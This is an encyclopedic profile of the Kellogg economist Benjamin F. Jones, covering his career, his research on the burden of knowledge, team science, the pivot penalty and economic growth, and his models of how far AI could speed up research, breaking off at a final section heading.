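# Benjamin F. Jones: Economist of Innovation and Science at Northwestern's Kellogg School

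## Who is Benjamin F. Jones, and what posts has he held?

Benjamin F. Jones (born 1972) is an American economist who studies how people produce new ideas and how those ideas raise living standards. At Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, he is a professor of strategy and holds the Gordon and Llura Gund Family chair in entrepreneurship. He previously worked at the US Treasury and the White House. His best-known thesis, the burden of knowledge, is that researchers must train longer and specialize more narrowly as knowledge accumulates. Since 2017 he has also written on artificial intelligence.

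Much of Jones's work belongs to the science of science, which uses large data sets on papers, patents, grants and careers to study how researchers work and what makes research succeed. He teaches a doctoral course on the subject. His Kellogg School of Management page describes it as a growing field that combines network methods and machine learning with econometrics, the statistical methods economists use to distinguish causation from coincidence. In June 2023 he and three colleagues published a survey of the field's data and methods in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

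Economists usually measure the effect of research on an economy by total factor productivity, or output per unit of labor and capital combined. Its growth is the part of output growth that increases in labor and capital don't explain. Suppose output grows by 3 percent in a year, labor by 1 percent and capital by 4 percent, and capital earns a third of all income. Labor then accounts for two thirds of a percentage point of growth and capital for one and a third points, leaving one point unexplained. Economists attribute that point mainly to better methods, though it also includes any errors in measuring the rest. A Cato Institute volume on the growth slowdown calls total factor productivity growth economists' "best measure of the pace of aggregate output-enhancing innovation".

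Better methods come largely from research, so anything that speeds up research should eventually raise total factor productivity. This is why people listen to an economist of science about AI. Many of the larger economic hopes for AI depend on machines that help make discoveries, and Jones had spent more than a decade measuring how scientists and inventors make them before he wrote his first paper on AI.

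He wrote that paper with Philippe Aghion and Charles I. Jones. Charles Jones, known as Chad, is a growth theorist at Stanford University who wrote the textbook *Introduction to Economic Growth* and a reading list, *References on Economic Growth* (2002). Readers easily confuse the two Joneses because both write about ideas, growth and AI, and "Jones" alone in a discussion of these subjects may mean either.

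### From engineering to economics

Jones graduated summa cum laude from Princeton in 1995 with a degree in aerospace engineering and won the Pyne Honor Prize, the university's highest general award for an undergraduate. He then studied economics at Magdalen College, Oxford, as a Rhodes Scholar and received an MPhil in 1997. In 1996 he also taught introductory microeconomics at an institute in Kazakhstan.

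Jones worked at the US Treasury from 1997 to 1998. His 2017 curriculum vitae gives his title as special assistant to Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers, an economist who became Treasury Secretary in 1999. More than twenty years later, Jones and Summers published a paper together on what society gains from spending on innovation.

Jones entered the doctoral program at MIT in 1999 and finished in 2003. Daron Acemoglu, Abhijit Banerjee and Sendhil Mullainathan advised him; the first two have since won the Nobel prize in economics. Kellogg hired him as an assistant professor in 2003, promoted him to associate professor in 2007, gave him tenure in 2009 and appointed him to the Gund chair in 2014. His 2019 curriculum vitae also lists him as associate dean for innovation and impact from 2017 to 2018.

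### At the Council of Economic Advisers

In 2010 Jones became senior economist for macroeconomics at the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Congress created the Council in 1946 to give presidents objective economic advice. It has a chairman and two members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, and a small staff. The senior economists on that staff come on leave from universities, agencies or research institutes. They represent the Council in meetings with other agencies and have the main responsibility for its analysis, according to the Council's *Economic Report of the President* (2011). There were eight senior economists at the end of 2010, and Jones was listed under "Macroeconomics, Innovation".

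The United States was then recovering from its worst recession since the 1930s, so the Council's macroeconomic work for 2010 covered measures to spur hiring, estimates of the 2009 stimulus law's effects, financial reform and budget priorities. It also covered innovation and infrastructure. The staff prepared a daily memo on the economy for the president and senior officials. Twice a year, the Council, the Treasury and the Office of Management and Budget produced the forecast behind the administration's budget proposals.

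Jones's share of this work is unrecorded because the report does not attribute chapters or memos to individual economists. The chapter closest to his interests is the third, "The Foundations of Growth", which treats physical capital, skills and innovation as the main sources of growth. In its summary, the Council of Economic Advisers complained that the country had neglected them for years. The chapter has separate parts on basic research, patents, antitrust, the tax credit for research, and entrepreneurship. Jones had argued for federal support of science in a June 2010 *Newsweek* piece, "Why Science Needs a Nudge from Washington, D.C." He may have contributed to the chapter, but so may Aaron Chatterji, another senior economist who also had innovation in his brief. The two later wrote two papers on educational technology for the Hamilton Project, a policy program at the Brookings Institution.

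### Two programs at Kellogg

After Washington, Jones became faculty director of Kellogg's Innovation and Entrepreneurship Initiative in 2013 and ran it with Linda Darragh, its executive director. Kellogg had launched the initiative in the summer of 2012, under Dean Sally Blount's seven-year plan, to get separate departments and centers to work together on courses for founders and investors. According to *Course Pathways* (Aylward, 2017), the school added 12 courses in 2012, and by early 2017 students could choose from nearly 60, taught by more than 80 people. Sixty percent of full-time MBA students took at least one course on startups.

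The Initiative also gave students practical help. Its Zell Fellows Program, which began in the 2013–14 academic year, had supported 57 students by 2017, and the startups in its new-venture track had raised more than $25 million by September 2016. A second fellowship gave students workspace and mentors for the summer after graduation. In early 2017, 13 students tried out a term in San Francisco that combined classes with internships at startups and venture capital firms. Aylward published these figures on the school's own site, and they cannot show how many of the companies would have existed, or raised the money, without the program.

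Jones no longer runs the Initiative, though Brookings' page *Ben Jones* still gives him the title. He held the post in September 2019, when he last updated that year's curriculum vitae. Darragh announced her retirement in the summer of 2021, and that September the school put David Schonthal, a clinical professor of strategy, in charge of entrepreneurship programs. The school's news round-up *Kellogg launches Executive Board for Asia* reported the appointment without mentioning Jones. Today the Kellogg School of Management runs "Entrepreneurship at Kellogg" at the Initiative's old web address, with Schonthal as director. Jones's term most likely ended with the 2021 reorganization, but no exact date is available.

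His current post of this kind is closer to his research. On September 6, 2023, Kellogg opened the Ryan Institute on Complexity with a $25 million gift from the Ryan Family Foundation. Jones directs it with the physicist Dashun Wang and the sociologist Brian Uzzi, both Kellogg professors and regular coauthors of his. The institute defines a complex system as one with many interdependent parts whose interactions produce behavior that is hard to predict from the parts alone. Cities, financial markets and large language models are examples. Jones prefers the example of carbon, because pencil lead and diamond consist of the same atoms arranged differently. Similarly, a list of ingredients cannot explain why one business or idea is exceptional.

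The institute's first subjects were social networks, invention, and partnerships between people and machines. Its founders also wanted to change how a business school does research. Business school professors traditionally work alone or in pairs, but the institute copies natural science laboratories, with postdoctoral researchers, doctoral students and heavy computing. Jones told Bleizeffer (2023), in *$25 Million Gift Funds Kellogg’s First-Of-Its-Kind Research Institute For Complex Problems*, that data on this scale take many hours of skilled work and more tools than one discipline has. Wang recalled in the same interview that he had data on failure but no good way to establish causes. Jones pointed him to textbook methods from economics, and within ten minutes of their first lunch they had a project.

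Jones most wanted the institute to explain where breakthroughs come from. He told Bleizeffer that new ideas mostly combine old ones, and that with so many possible combinations, "novelty is easy," but novelty that makes a difference is rare. He expected generative AI to greatly increase the amount of material researchers have to sort through.

### Other roles and honors

Jones has been with the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main network of academic economists in the United States, since 2005, and co-directs its Innovation Policy Working Group. Brookings made him a nonresident senior fellow in 2019. He holds the same title at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington innovation policy think tank, according to IFP's *Benjamin Jones*. In 2018 he consulted for Exxon Mobil on a project to improve research productivity.

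Jones won the Stanley Reiter Best Paper Award in 2011 for "Age and Great Invention", his study of the rising age at which scientists make their great discoveries. Kellogg's faculty chose it as the best of the papers published between 2007 and 2010, according to the Kellogg School of Management's *Age and great invention* (2011). He has also earned recognition from his students, as a finalist for the school's L.G. Lavengood Outstanding Professor of the Year Award in the 2000s and again in 2017, and as its winner for 2023–24.

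### Why some countries grow and others do not

Half of Jones's research is about invention, and the other half is about why some countries are rich and others poor. Much of his work on the second subject depends on finding events that the affected economies did not cause.

Jones wrote the first of these studies, "Do Leaders Matter?" (2005), with the economist Benjamin Olken. Growth in many countries swings sharply from one decade to the next, and causes that change slowly, such as geography, cannot easily explain the swings. Changes of leader might explain them, but leaders seldom change at random. Voters throw out governments in a slump, for example, and the recovery that follows might have come anyway. Jones and Olken therefore looked at leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, because economic conditions do not determine when such deaths occur, and compared growth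 before and after each death. Growth shifted by more than chance would explain, and the effect was strongest in autocracies, especially where the ruler faced few constraints.

China after Mao Zedong's death in 1976 is the obvious example. The method shows that leaders make a difference, for good or ill, but not which of their policies caused the difference. In a 2009 paper, the pair again relied on chance, comparing assassination attempts that killed a leader with attempts that failed. Countries whose autocrats were killed tended to move toward democracy afterwards.

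Jones next studied the economic effects of temperature with Olken and Melissa Dell. Hot countries are on average poorer than cool ones, but they differ in so many other ways that comparing them reveals little about the effect of heat. In "Temperature Shocks and Economic Growth" (2012), the three instead compared warmer and cooler years within each country over half a century. In poor countries, a year that was 1°C warmer reduced growth by about 1.3 percentage points; in rich countries, they found no clear effect. Warmer years in poor countries harmed industry and political stability as well as farming. A companion paper from 2009 argued that adaptation may offset a large part of such short-run losses over time, so forecasts based on the 2012 estimate could overstate the cost of a permanently warmer climate.

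David Barker criticized the 2012 paper in *Econ Journal Watch* in September 2023. He called its division of countries into rich and poor untenable, and found that the results disappeared under methods he considered more reasonable. This objection is central because the paper's main finding applies only to the countries classed as poor. It does less damage to the broader claim that heat harms economies, for which Dell, Jones and Olken had reviewed many other studies in 2014. Jones's list, *Publications and Working Papers*, includes no reply to Barker, but it does include a September 2025 working paper, written with Olken and two others, on a bias in estimates of the effects of temperature shocks.

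The third line of work concerns human capital, which is workers' skills and knowledge. To estimate how much of the income gap between countries it explains, economists usually converted all workers into unskilled workers and added them up. A person who earned twice the unskilled wage counted as two. By this method, human capital explained rather little of the gap. In "The Human Capital Stock" (2014), Jones objected that adding workers up this way assumes enough laborers could replace a surgeon. When skilled and unskilled workers are imperfect substitutes, a skilled worker's wage depends on scarcity as well as skill.

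A made-up example shows how much this can matter. A rich and a poor country pay skilled workers the same premium over unskilled ones, but the rich country has ten times as many skilled workers for each unskilled worker. That larger supply should push the premium down, so something must be making the rich country's skilled workers more productive. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, meaning that employers hire 2 percent relatively more skilled workers when their relative wage falls by 1 percent, it must raise their productivity by a factor of ten. Jones attributed such differences to human capital, especially the advanced, specialized knowledge of skilled workers in rich countries. Measured this way, human capital could explain a large part of the income gap.

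Francesco Caselli and Antonio Ciccone responded in a comment in the *American Economic Review*, and Jones published a reply there in March 2019. They disagree about what the factor of ten represents. Caselli and Ciccone pointed out that skilled workers might be more productive in rich countries because of the technology and institutions around them rather than their human capital. Figures on wages and employment alone cannot settle this, since both explanations fit them equally well. Studying people who move from a poor country to a rich one is a better test, because they bring their skills but not the old country's technology.

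## Why does he think invention gets harder for individuals?

Jones credits specialized knowledge with much of rich countries' income, but every generation must learn that knowledge again. Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, starts by contrasting knowledge with other kinds of wealth. Parents can sign over a factory to their children, but the children must learn chemistry themselves, at a limited speed and in a limited lifetime. Isaac Newton said he had seen further by standing on the shoulders of giants. Jones added that "one must first climb up their backs", and that the climb gets longer as knowledge accumulates.

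A would-be inventor can respond by studying longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by mastering a narrower subject. A narrow specialist will often have ideas she cannot carry out alone, so specialization leads to teamwork. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip, and the project lagged until Federico Faggin, who did, took it on. In the final version of the paper, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Jones (2009) again argues that longer training and narrower expertise both reduce what one person can achieve.

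In the formal model, knowledge is a circle, and each subject is a different point on it. An inventor chooses how much of the circle to cover, her breadth *b*, and must learn each subject to its current depth, *D*. The amount she learns is *b* × *D*, and the cost of her education rises with it. Ideas then come to her at random, and each requires some breadth of expertise. If she covers a quarter of the circle and her idea requires 60 percent of it, she needs two partners.

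Jones left open whether *D* rises, since new ideas can replace or simplify old ones and so reduce the burden. Longer education alone does not prove that the burden is rising, because in the model people also study more when a growing market makes inventions more valuable. Longer study combined with narrower expertise does indicate a rising burden. If people learn 20 percent more than their predecessors but cover 20 percent less of the circle, depth must have risen by half (1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5).

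The model also predicts that deep fields will have narrower specialists and bigger teams than shallow ones, but not longer training. Because people can choose their field, lifetime incomes should even out across fields, and in the model this makes the amount of education even out too.

### Evidence from ordinary patents

Jones tested these predictions on 2.1 million US patents granted between 1975 and 1999. Patents do not give inventors' ages, so he wrote a program that looked up names and zip codes on a birthday website and found birth dates for about 56,000 people. Among inventors who first patented between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by about 0.6 years per decade. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.70 to 2.25 over the period, and on US patents it grew by 17 percent per decade.

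He measured specialization by checking how often inventors changed technological field from one patent to the next. He used only inventors working alone, because a team can enter a new field by recruiting someone who already knows it. Their tendency to switch fell by about 6 percent per decade. Team size rose in all 36 technological categories, age at first patent rose in 29, and switching fell in 34.

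The comparison between fields matched the model's predictions. In 30 of the 36 categories, inventors obtained their first patent at about 29, whether they worked on furniture or nuclear technology. Team size varied far more, from 1.41 inventors per patent for amusement devices to 2.90 for drugs. Jones also estimated how much knowledge lay behind each patent by counting the earlier patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with larger citation trees had more inventors. Larger teams cited less, so freer citation does not explain this pattern.

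The age figures are the weakest part of this evidence. They cover only 7.5 percent of US inventors. Those inventors are not typical, because patents list a zip code only when the inventor has not yet assigned the rights to an employer, but Jones found that adjusting for this made little difference. A first patent is also only a rough sign that training has ended, and 25 years is a short time to observe a process that should have run for centuries.

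### Later starts among great inventors

The manuscript of "Age and Great Invention" (2010) on the Kellogg School of Management's site uses data on all 547 Nobel Prize winners in physics, chemistry, medicine and economics from 1901 to 2003, and on 286 inventors from two almanacs of technology. For the prizewinners, Jones recorded their age when they did the work, since the prize can come decades later. The average age at great achievement rose by about six years over the 20th century, or about eight after he adjusted for field and country of birth.

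An aging population could produce such a rise by itself. Suppose 30-year-old scientists are twice as likely as 60-year-olds to make a breakthrough. If there are equal numbers of each, two thirds of breakthroughs come from the 30-year-olds, and the average age at breakthrough is 40. If the number of 60-year-olds then doubles, the average rises to 45, though no one's abilities have changed.

Jones modeled the chance that a breakthrough came from someone of a given age as the share of the population at that age multiplied by the typical creative potential of people that age. He took the population shares from the US census, which restricted this part of the study to Americans, and estimated how potential must have changed to fit the observed breakthroughs. He let potential change separately at the beginning and end of careers, and found a shift only at the beginning. The estimated age at which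 people who made breakthroughs became active in research rose from 23 in 1900 to 31 in 2000, and their most creative age rose from about 30 to nearly 40. They did not make up for the lost years with better work later in life. This change accounted for about 60 percent of the eight-year rise in age at breakthrough, and the aging population accounted for the rest.

More training is the obvious reason for a later start, and prizewinners at the end of the century were about four years older when they received their highest degrees than those at the beginning. To test whether training causes the delay, Jones looked at future winners who were between their undergraduate and graduate degrees when a world war broke out. They finished their doctorates about two years later than others. Those interrupted by the Second World War also made their great discoveries two to three years later, though the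 First World War had little such effect. Even talented people apparently could not skip the training they had missed.

Physics offers another test because it went through a revolution. Jones studied it with the economist Bruce Weinberg in a 2011 paper on 525 Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine. Before 1905, according to Ohio State University's *Stroke of Genius Strikes Later in Life*, about two thirds of winners had done their prizewinning work before 40 and a fifth before 30. By 2000, almost none had done it before 30. Physicists, however, got younger before they got older. The share who did their prizewinning work by 30 peaked at 31 percent in 1923, and the share who did it by 40 peaked at 78 percent in 1934, as the Kellogg School of Management reported. Quantum mechanics was then replacing much of the old theory, so a newcomer had less to learn before reaching the frontier.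 Chemistry and medicine had neither a similar revolution nor a similar peak. One revolution in one field can't prove that having more to learn delays discovery, but simple explanations based on health or longer lives cannot easily explain a reversal that occurred only in physics.

Funding rules are a more serious rival explanation. *The Effects of Aging on Researchers' Publication and Citation Patterns* cites figures from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. The average age at which researchers with PhDs received their first NIH grant as lead investigator rose from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004. If training lengthened at the rate Jones found among prizewinners, it would explain little more than one year of that increase. Much of the rest probably reflects competition for grants and the wait for a faculty job.

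Jones had considered a version of this objection, in which scientists train longer to build a reputation that wins grants. He replied that prizewinning economists also did their great work later and later, although they had little need of large grants. This fairly answers the claim that grants explain the whole trend. But it doesn't show how much of the recent delay in biology and medicine comes from knowledge and how much from institutions, and it relies on a Nobel prize that has been awarded only since 1969.

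Business founders are also older than people often imagine. In "Age and High Growth Entrepreneurship" (2020), Pierre Azoulay, Jones, Daniel Kim and Javier Miranda used US administrative records on 2.7 million people who founded companies between 2007 and 2014 and hired at least one employee. Their average age at founding was about 42, and it was 45 for the fastest-growing one in a thousand firms. Founders with experience in the same industry were much more likely to succeed, which fits the idea that people need time to learn what is already known in a field. But older founders also tend to have more savings and contacts, which could also help explain their success. The researchers compared founders of different ages and did not examine whether founders have been getting older.

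### Why specialists need teams, and what limits them

Jones's patent data began in 1975. In "The Increasing Dominance of Teams in Production of Knowledge" (2007), he, Stefan Wuchty and Brian Uzzi went back another two decades, using 19.9 million scientific papers as well as 2.1 million patents. The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Expensive equipment cannot fully explain the increase, because mathematicians and social scientists also began working in teams more often. Teams wrote 17.5 percent of social science papers in 1955 and 51.5 percent in 2000, according to *The Science of Collaboration*.

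Teams' papers also received more citations than solo papers, and the gap widened over time. In science and engineering, papers by two authors received 1.3 times as many citations as solo papers in the 1950s and 1.74 times as many in the 1990s. By the end of the period, a team's paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations.

Some of the extra authors may have contributed very little. *Measuring Co-Authorship and Networking-Adjusted Scientific Impact* notes that careers increasingly depend on publication counts and that studies have repeatedly found "gift" authorship, in which a paper lists people who did not earn the credit. Gift authorship surely inflates the growth of scientific teams. The number of inventors per patent also rose, but gift credit explains that less well because US law requires a patent to name its true inventors. More authors can also mean more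 people citing their own paper, but when Wuchty, Jones and Uzzi removed self-citations, the teams' citation advantage shrank by only 5 to 10 percent. Large teams also tend to build on recent and popular work, which draws citations quickly whatever its lasting value.

Even where the teamwork is real, people may work together for reasons other than a growing burden of knowledge. *Inventing Modern Invention* (2024) links the growth of teamwork in the United States to a systemic shift in how people invented, which also brought a surge in novelty. Each new technology can be combined with many older ones, and a team can search more of these combinations than a lone inventor can. This account is compatible with Jones's, and the paper accepts that inventors now face longer learning curves, but it explains teamwork as a response to greater opportunity as well as to personal limits.

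Teamwork also makes it hard to tell how good each member is. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones studied this problem in "Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention" (2019), using 24 million papers and 3.9 million patents. It's impossible to tell from one joint paper who made it a success, but most researchers also work alone or with other people. If Bob's papers do badly whoever his coauthors are, while Ann's do badly only when she works with Bob, then Bob probably has the lower individual impact. Ahmadpoor and Jones applied this reasoning to whole networks of coauthors at once. They gave each person a citation index and looked for the kind of average of the members' indices that best predicted how many citations the team's work received.

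They chose from a family of averages that differ only in one exponent. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones (2025) explains that an exponent of 1 gives the ordinary average and −1 gives the harmonic mean, while at minus infinity only the smallest value counts. According to the Kellogg School of Management's summary, team impact was typically close to the harmonic mean, so the less cited members predicted it better than the more cited ones.

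The harmonic mean is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals. For two researchers with indices of 10 and 2, the ordinary average is 6, but the harmonic mean is 2 ÷ (1/10 + 1/2), or about 3.3. Doubling the stronger researcher's index to 20 raises the harmonic mean only to 3.6, while doubling the weaker one's to 4 raises it to 5.7. If the weaker index stays at 2, the harmonic mean cannot exceed twice that, or 4, however high the stronger index is. The team's impact is this mean multiplied by a bonus for teamwork, which Ahmadpoor and Jones found to be substantial.

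One would expect results near the harmonic mean if each specialist does a part that the others cannot, because one weak part then holds back the whole project. This also gives researchers a reason to find partners of similar standing. If two people have an index of 10 and two have an index of 2, pairing like with like gives harmonic means of 10 and 2, a total of 12, while two mixed pairs total only 6.7. Teams in every field did tend to form among people with similar indices.

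However, the study cannot fully separate the effect of the people from the effect of the projects they choose. A famous scientist may save her best ideas for famous colleagues and give her students safer, smaller ones. Her papers with students would then receive few citations even if the students did excellent work. Still, the index predicts the success of papers and patents that Ahmadpoor and Jones left out of the calculation, and it identifies members of the National Academy of Sciences better than existing measures do. The Academy test is weaker because academies probably consider citations when electing members.

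### The pivot penalty

If expertise has become narrower, researchers should find it harder to change subject. Jones tested this with Ryan Hill, Dashun Wang and three others in "The Pivot Penalty in Research", which *Nature* published in May 2025. They measured how far each paper was from its author's earlier work by comparing the journals it cited with those the author had cited before. A paper that cites the same mix of journals scores 0, and one that cites none of the same journals scores 1. If a researcher has always cited journals A and B equally, a paper that cites B and C equally scores 0.5. For patents, they compared technology classes.

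The study covered 25.8 million papers and 1.7 million patents from 1970 to 2015, according to Academica's *We must address the “pivot penalty” that affects researchers exploring new fields*. Hill and his colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5 percent most cited in its field and year. About 7 percent of the papers closest to their authors' earlier work were hits, compared with about 2 percent of those furthest from it. The decline appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage.

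The penalty has grown over time, which is the important finding for the burden of knowledge, since a penalty alone would show only that experience is useful. In the San Francisco Fed's *AI in Research & Development* (2026), a talk with slides, Jones compared the 1970s, 1990s and 2010s and showed that impact fell more steeply with distance in each later period. He connected this with Einstein's 1932 remark that knowledge had deepened in every science while "the assimilative power of the human intellect is and remains strictly limited".

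In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer praised the data but thought the preprint had neglected other explanations. For example, the rewards of changing subject may come after the period in which citations are counted, or journals' preferences may have changed. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance. The published paper addresses some of these objections. Preprints far from their authors' usual work were less likely to reach a journal, and distant patents had less impact in the market, so the penalty does not depend on citations alone. It also appeared when outside events, such as the COVID-19 pandemic, drew researchers into new subjects.

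Gatekeepers may be responsible for part of the penalty. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to doctoral programs in a new discipline are already at a disadvantage, before they have any expertise or reputation to lose. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new discipline removes about three quarters of that disadvantage. A letter doesn't add to what an applicant knows, so some of the disadvantage seems to come from evaluators' doubts about outsiders, although such letters may also go to applicants who have learned more of the subject. The doubts have some basis, since applicants who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to do exceptional work. If admissions committees and journal editors have become more suspicious of outsiders since the 1970s, the penalty could have grown even if newcomers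 have no more to learn than before.

### What it means for growth

The burden of knowledge matters for the whole economy because progress comes from many individual inventors. In the simplest version of Jones's model, productivity grows in the long run at the rate

*g* = (1 − σ)*n* / [1 − χ + β(δ − 1/ε)].

Here *n* is population growth and σ is the extent to which inventors get in each other's way. χ measures how much existing technology helps people invent more, and β how much a broader education raises an inventor's output. δ sets how fast depth grows with technology, and ε how quickly the cost of education rises with the amount learned. When expertise is narrowing, δ − 1/ε is positive and lowers growth. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, σ is 0, χ is 0.5 and the breadth of expertise stays constant, productivity grows by 2 percent a year. If narrowing expertise makes the last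 term 0.5, growth falls to 1 percent. In either case, growth would stop if the population stopped growing.

Jones used this to explain why total factor productivity did not grow any faster in the 20th century, even though the number of researchers in rich countries rose rapidly. Patents per American research worker fell by about half after 1975, and he attributed the fall to larger teams, which share each patent among more people. The growth in team size explains only part of the fall. An increase from 1.70 to 2.25 inventors per patent lowers patents per inventor by 24 percent, and growth in team size of 17 percent per decade lowers them by about a third over 25 years. Late starts also explain only part of the decline in individual contributions. Jones estimated that they cut a great inventor's lifetime potential by 30 percent over the century, while the average research worker's contribution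 to productivity fell by 70 percent.

Another possible cause is that the easiest discoveries came first, which economists call "fishing out". Jones accepts that this may be happening too, and says productivity figures alone cannot distinguish it from the burden of knowledge. In his essay *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, Maxwell Tabarrok disputes that ideas inherently get harder to find. Scientific institutions may be wasting the extra money they receive, or good ideas may face more obstacles to becoming products and buildings. Either would slow productivity growth, as a heavier burden of knowledge would, but neither explains why solo inventors now change fields less often.

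Jones never considered the slowdown inevitable. Knowledge could become so useful that each inventor achieves more despite having more to learn first. Another scientific revolution could simplify a field, as quantum mechanics apparently did, and better teaching could shorten training. He has since suggested that AI may also help counter the slowdown, because it can draw on far more knowledge than any one person.

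## How did AI enter his work, and how much does he think it can speed up research?

Jones traces his interest in AI to a 2017 dinner in Toronto, at a conference that brought economists together with technologists, some of them from Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory. The guests watched a video of an AI teaching itself to play a first-person shooter game, with little instruction except to survive. At first it banged into walls and got stuck in corners. After about 12 hours of training it ran through the maze easily, and by the end of the day it was killing every human player. Telling the story in KQED's *To Thrive Alongside AI, Find the Bottlenecks*, a 2026 episode of a podcast produced by the Ryan Institute, Jones said that the hair stood up on the back of his neck and that the experience led him to start writing about AI earlier than most people.

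His writing was calmer than that reaction. Aghion, Jones and Jones drafted *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* in 2017 and published it in 2019. They treat AI as the latest stage of automation that began at least 200 years ago with the spinning jenny and the steam engine. They start from a 1998 model by the economist Joseph Zeira, in which people do each task until a machine can. In its simplest form, income per worker grows in the long run at the rate *g*/(1 − α), where *g* is the growth rate of general technology and α is the share of income that goes to capital. Automation raises α. If *g* is 1 percent and α rises from a third to a half, growth rises from 1.5 to 2 percent. By this logic, two centuries of automation should have brought ever faster growth and an ever larger share for capital, but the growth rate and capital's share both stayed roughly constant for most of the 20th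 century.

Baumol's cost disease helps explain why. William Baumol observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while slow-improving ones take up a growing share of spending. In his San Francisco Fed talk, Jones illustrated this with a combine harvester, which can bring in millions of pounds of corn in a day. Corn is now so cheap that people spend little of their income on it. A restaurant still needs a cook and waiters, as it did 50 years ago, and people spend far more on restaurant meals than on computers. Machines take over more tasks, but spending on each automated task falls as it gets cheaper, so capital's share of income can stay steady even when automation is nearly complete. Growth then depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

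Computers are his favorite evidence. By his account, the number of calculations a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10<sup>17</sup> over five decades, while total factor productivity has roughly tripled. Even that tripling looks too high. Chad Jones and Christopher Tonetti, also an economist at Stanford, put total factor productivity growth in American private business at 1.2 percent a year since 1950, and at that rate productivity would not quite double in 50 years. Their 2026 paper, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, builds on the 2019 chapter.

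The chapter also considers what happens when AI automates research itself. Better ideas would then produce better machines, which would produce more ideas, and growth could in principle explode. Aghion and colleagues found that the cost disease can prevent this too, because the steps that resist automation hold back the rest. By Jones and Tonetti's summary, growth could still explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. In a footnote, Aghion and colleagues add that if some research steps still need people, AI could instead slow or even end growth by making it easier for rivals to take an innovator's business, discouraging investment in innovation.

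### An answer to the burden of knowledge

Jones's earlier work centers on how small a share of knowledge one person can learn, and AI appeals to him partly because it lacks that limit. He pictures research as a walk along an endless hallway of closed doors. Most open onto broom closets and a few onto palaces, and looking behind any of them takes effort. A specialist can judge only the doors near her subject. Language models are trained on text from every field, so they can generate combinations of ideas that no single expert would consider, and each question costs very little.

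His example is GNoME, a Google DeepMind system trained on known stable materials. It proposed about ten times as many new ones, which he likens to labeling doors that nobody had opened. GNoME and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, are specialized tools, and in April 2026 Jones still considered such tools the most powerful examples of AI in discovery. General language models have the breadth that specialists lack, but they make mistakes, which people find hardest to catch outside their own field, where they also most need the help.

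Choosing what to pursue is also only the first step. Knowing a protein's shape helps in designing a drug, but researchers must still find a compound that acts on the protein, then test it in cells, animals and people. So Jones moved from asking whether AI can be creative to asking how many of the steps it can perform.

### The 2025 model

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones divides a project into research tasks and asks how fast a laboratory with a fixed budget can make progress. The answer depends on three quantities:

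- The automation share is the fraction of tasks that machines perform. Microscopes and centrifuges count as machines, as well as AI.
- Machine productivity is how much machines accomplish at those tasks. What matters for the laboratory is their output per dollar compared with people's.
- The strength of bottlenecks, θ, is the exponent of the average that combines the tasks into overall progress. At 1 there are no bottlenecks, and they get stronger as θ falls. Jones uses −1, the harmonic mean, which he and Ahmadpoor had found in the median field.

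Suppose machines become infinitely productive at everything they already do. With θ = −1, progress speeds up by a factor of

1/(1 − *s*)²,

where *s* is the share of research spending that goes to machines. Official statistics put labor's share of research spending at around two thirds, so Jones sets *s* at one third. The factor is then 2.25.

The square comes from two gains. With a harmonic mean, a project behaves like a series of steps that each take time, and a laboratory that allocates its money well spends most on the steps that delay it most. If machines take a third of the budget, machine tasks cause a third of the delay. Perfect machines remove that delay, making the project 1.5 times as fast. They also cost nothing to use, so the laboratory can move that third of its budget to the remaining tasks and buy 1.5 times as much human work. The two gains multiply, so the project becomes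 2.25 times as fast.

Jones told his San Francisco audience that perfecting half of all research tasks would only double progress, because the harmonic mean of 1 and infinity is 2. With *s* at one half, the paper's formula gives a fourfold increase. The results differ because Jones held the effort on each remaining task fixed in the talk. In the paper, the laboratory also moves the freed half of its budget to the unfinished tasks, which doubles progress again.

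AI can also take over tasks people now do. If people keep a fraction ρ of their current tasks and machines are perfect at the rest, the factor becomes 1/[ρ(1 − *s*)]². With *s* still at one third, the ceilings are as follows.

| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | 225 times |

Jones defines transformative AI as AI that speeds up progress on some outcome tenfold. He chose ten because the Industrial Revolution raised economic growth by a factor of 10 to 20. By his formula, AI must take over at least about 53 percent of human research tasks to reach tenfold, however productive it is at them. Past that point, the productivity required falls quickly as AI takes over more tasks. If AI takes over 60 percent of human tasks, machines must become about 100 times as productive as they are now, but at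 80 percent a factor of about 10 is enough.

He applied this to a prediction by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, who imagined "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". If more than half of human research tasks require something a computer cannot do, such as handling samples, even millions of cheap geniuses will not make progress ten times as fast. If machines now perform half of all tasks and take over the rest without becoming more productive, progress again speeds up by a factor of only 2.25.

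AI is also only one kind of research machine. If it performs half of the machine tasks, and telescopes, particle accelerators and other equipment perform the rest, perfecting AI speeds up progress by only 44 percent. Bottlenecks arise again when improvements in separate fields combine into economic growth, since better solar cells cannot make up for stagnant construction. Jones therefore suggested a lower standard, "economically meaningful AI". If AI raised annual productivity growth from 1.8 to 2.6 percent, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's, compared with about 15 times without it.

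### How firm are the numbers?

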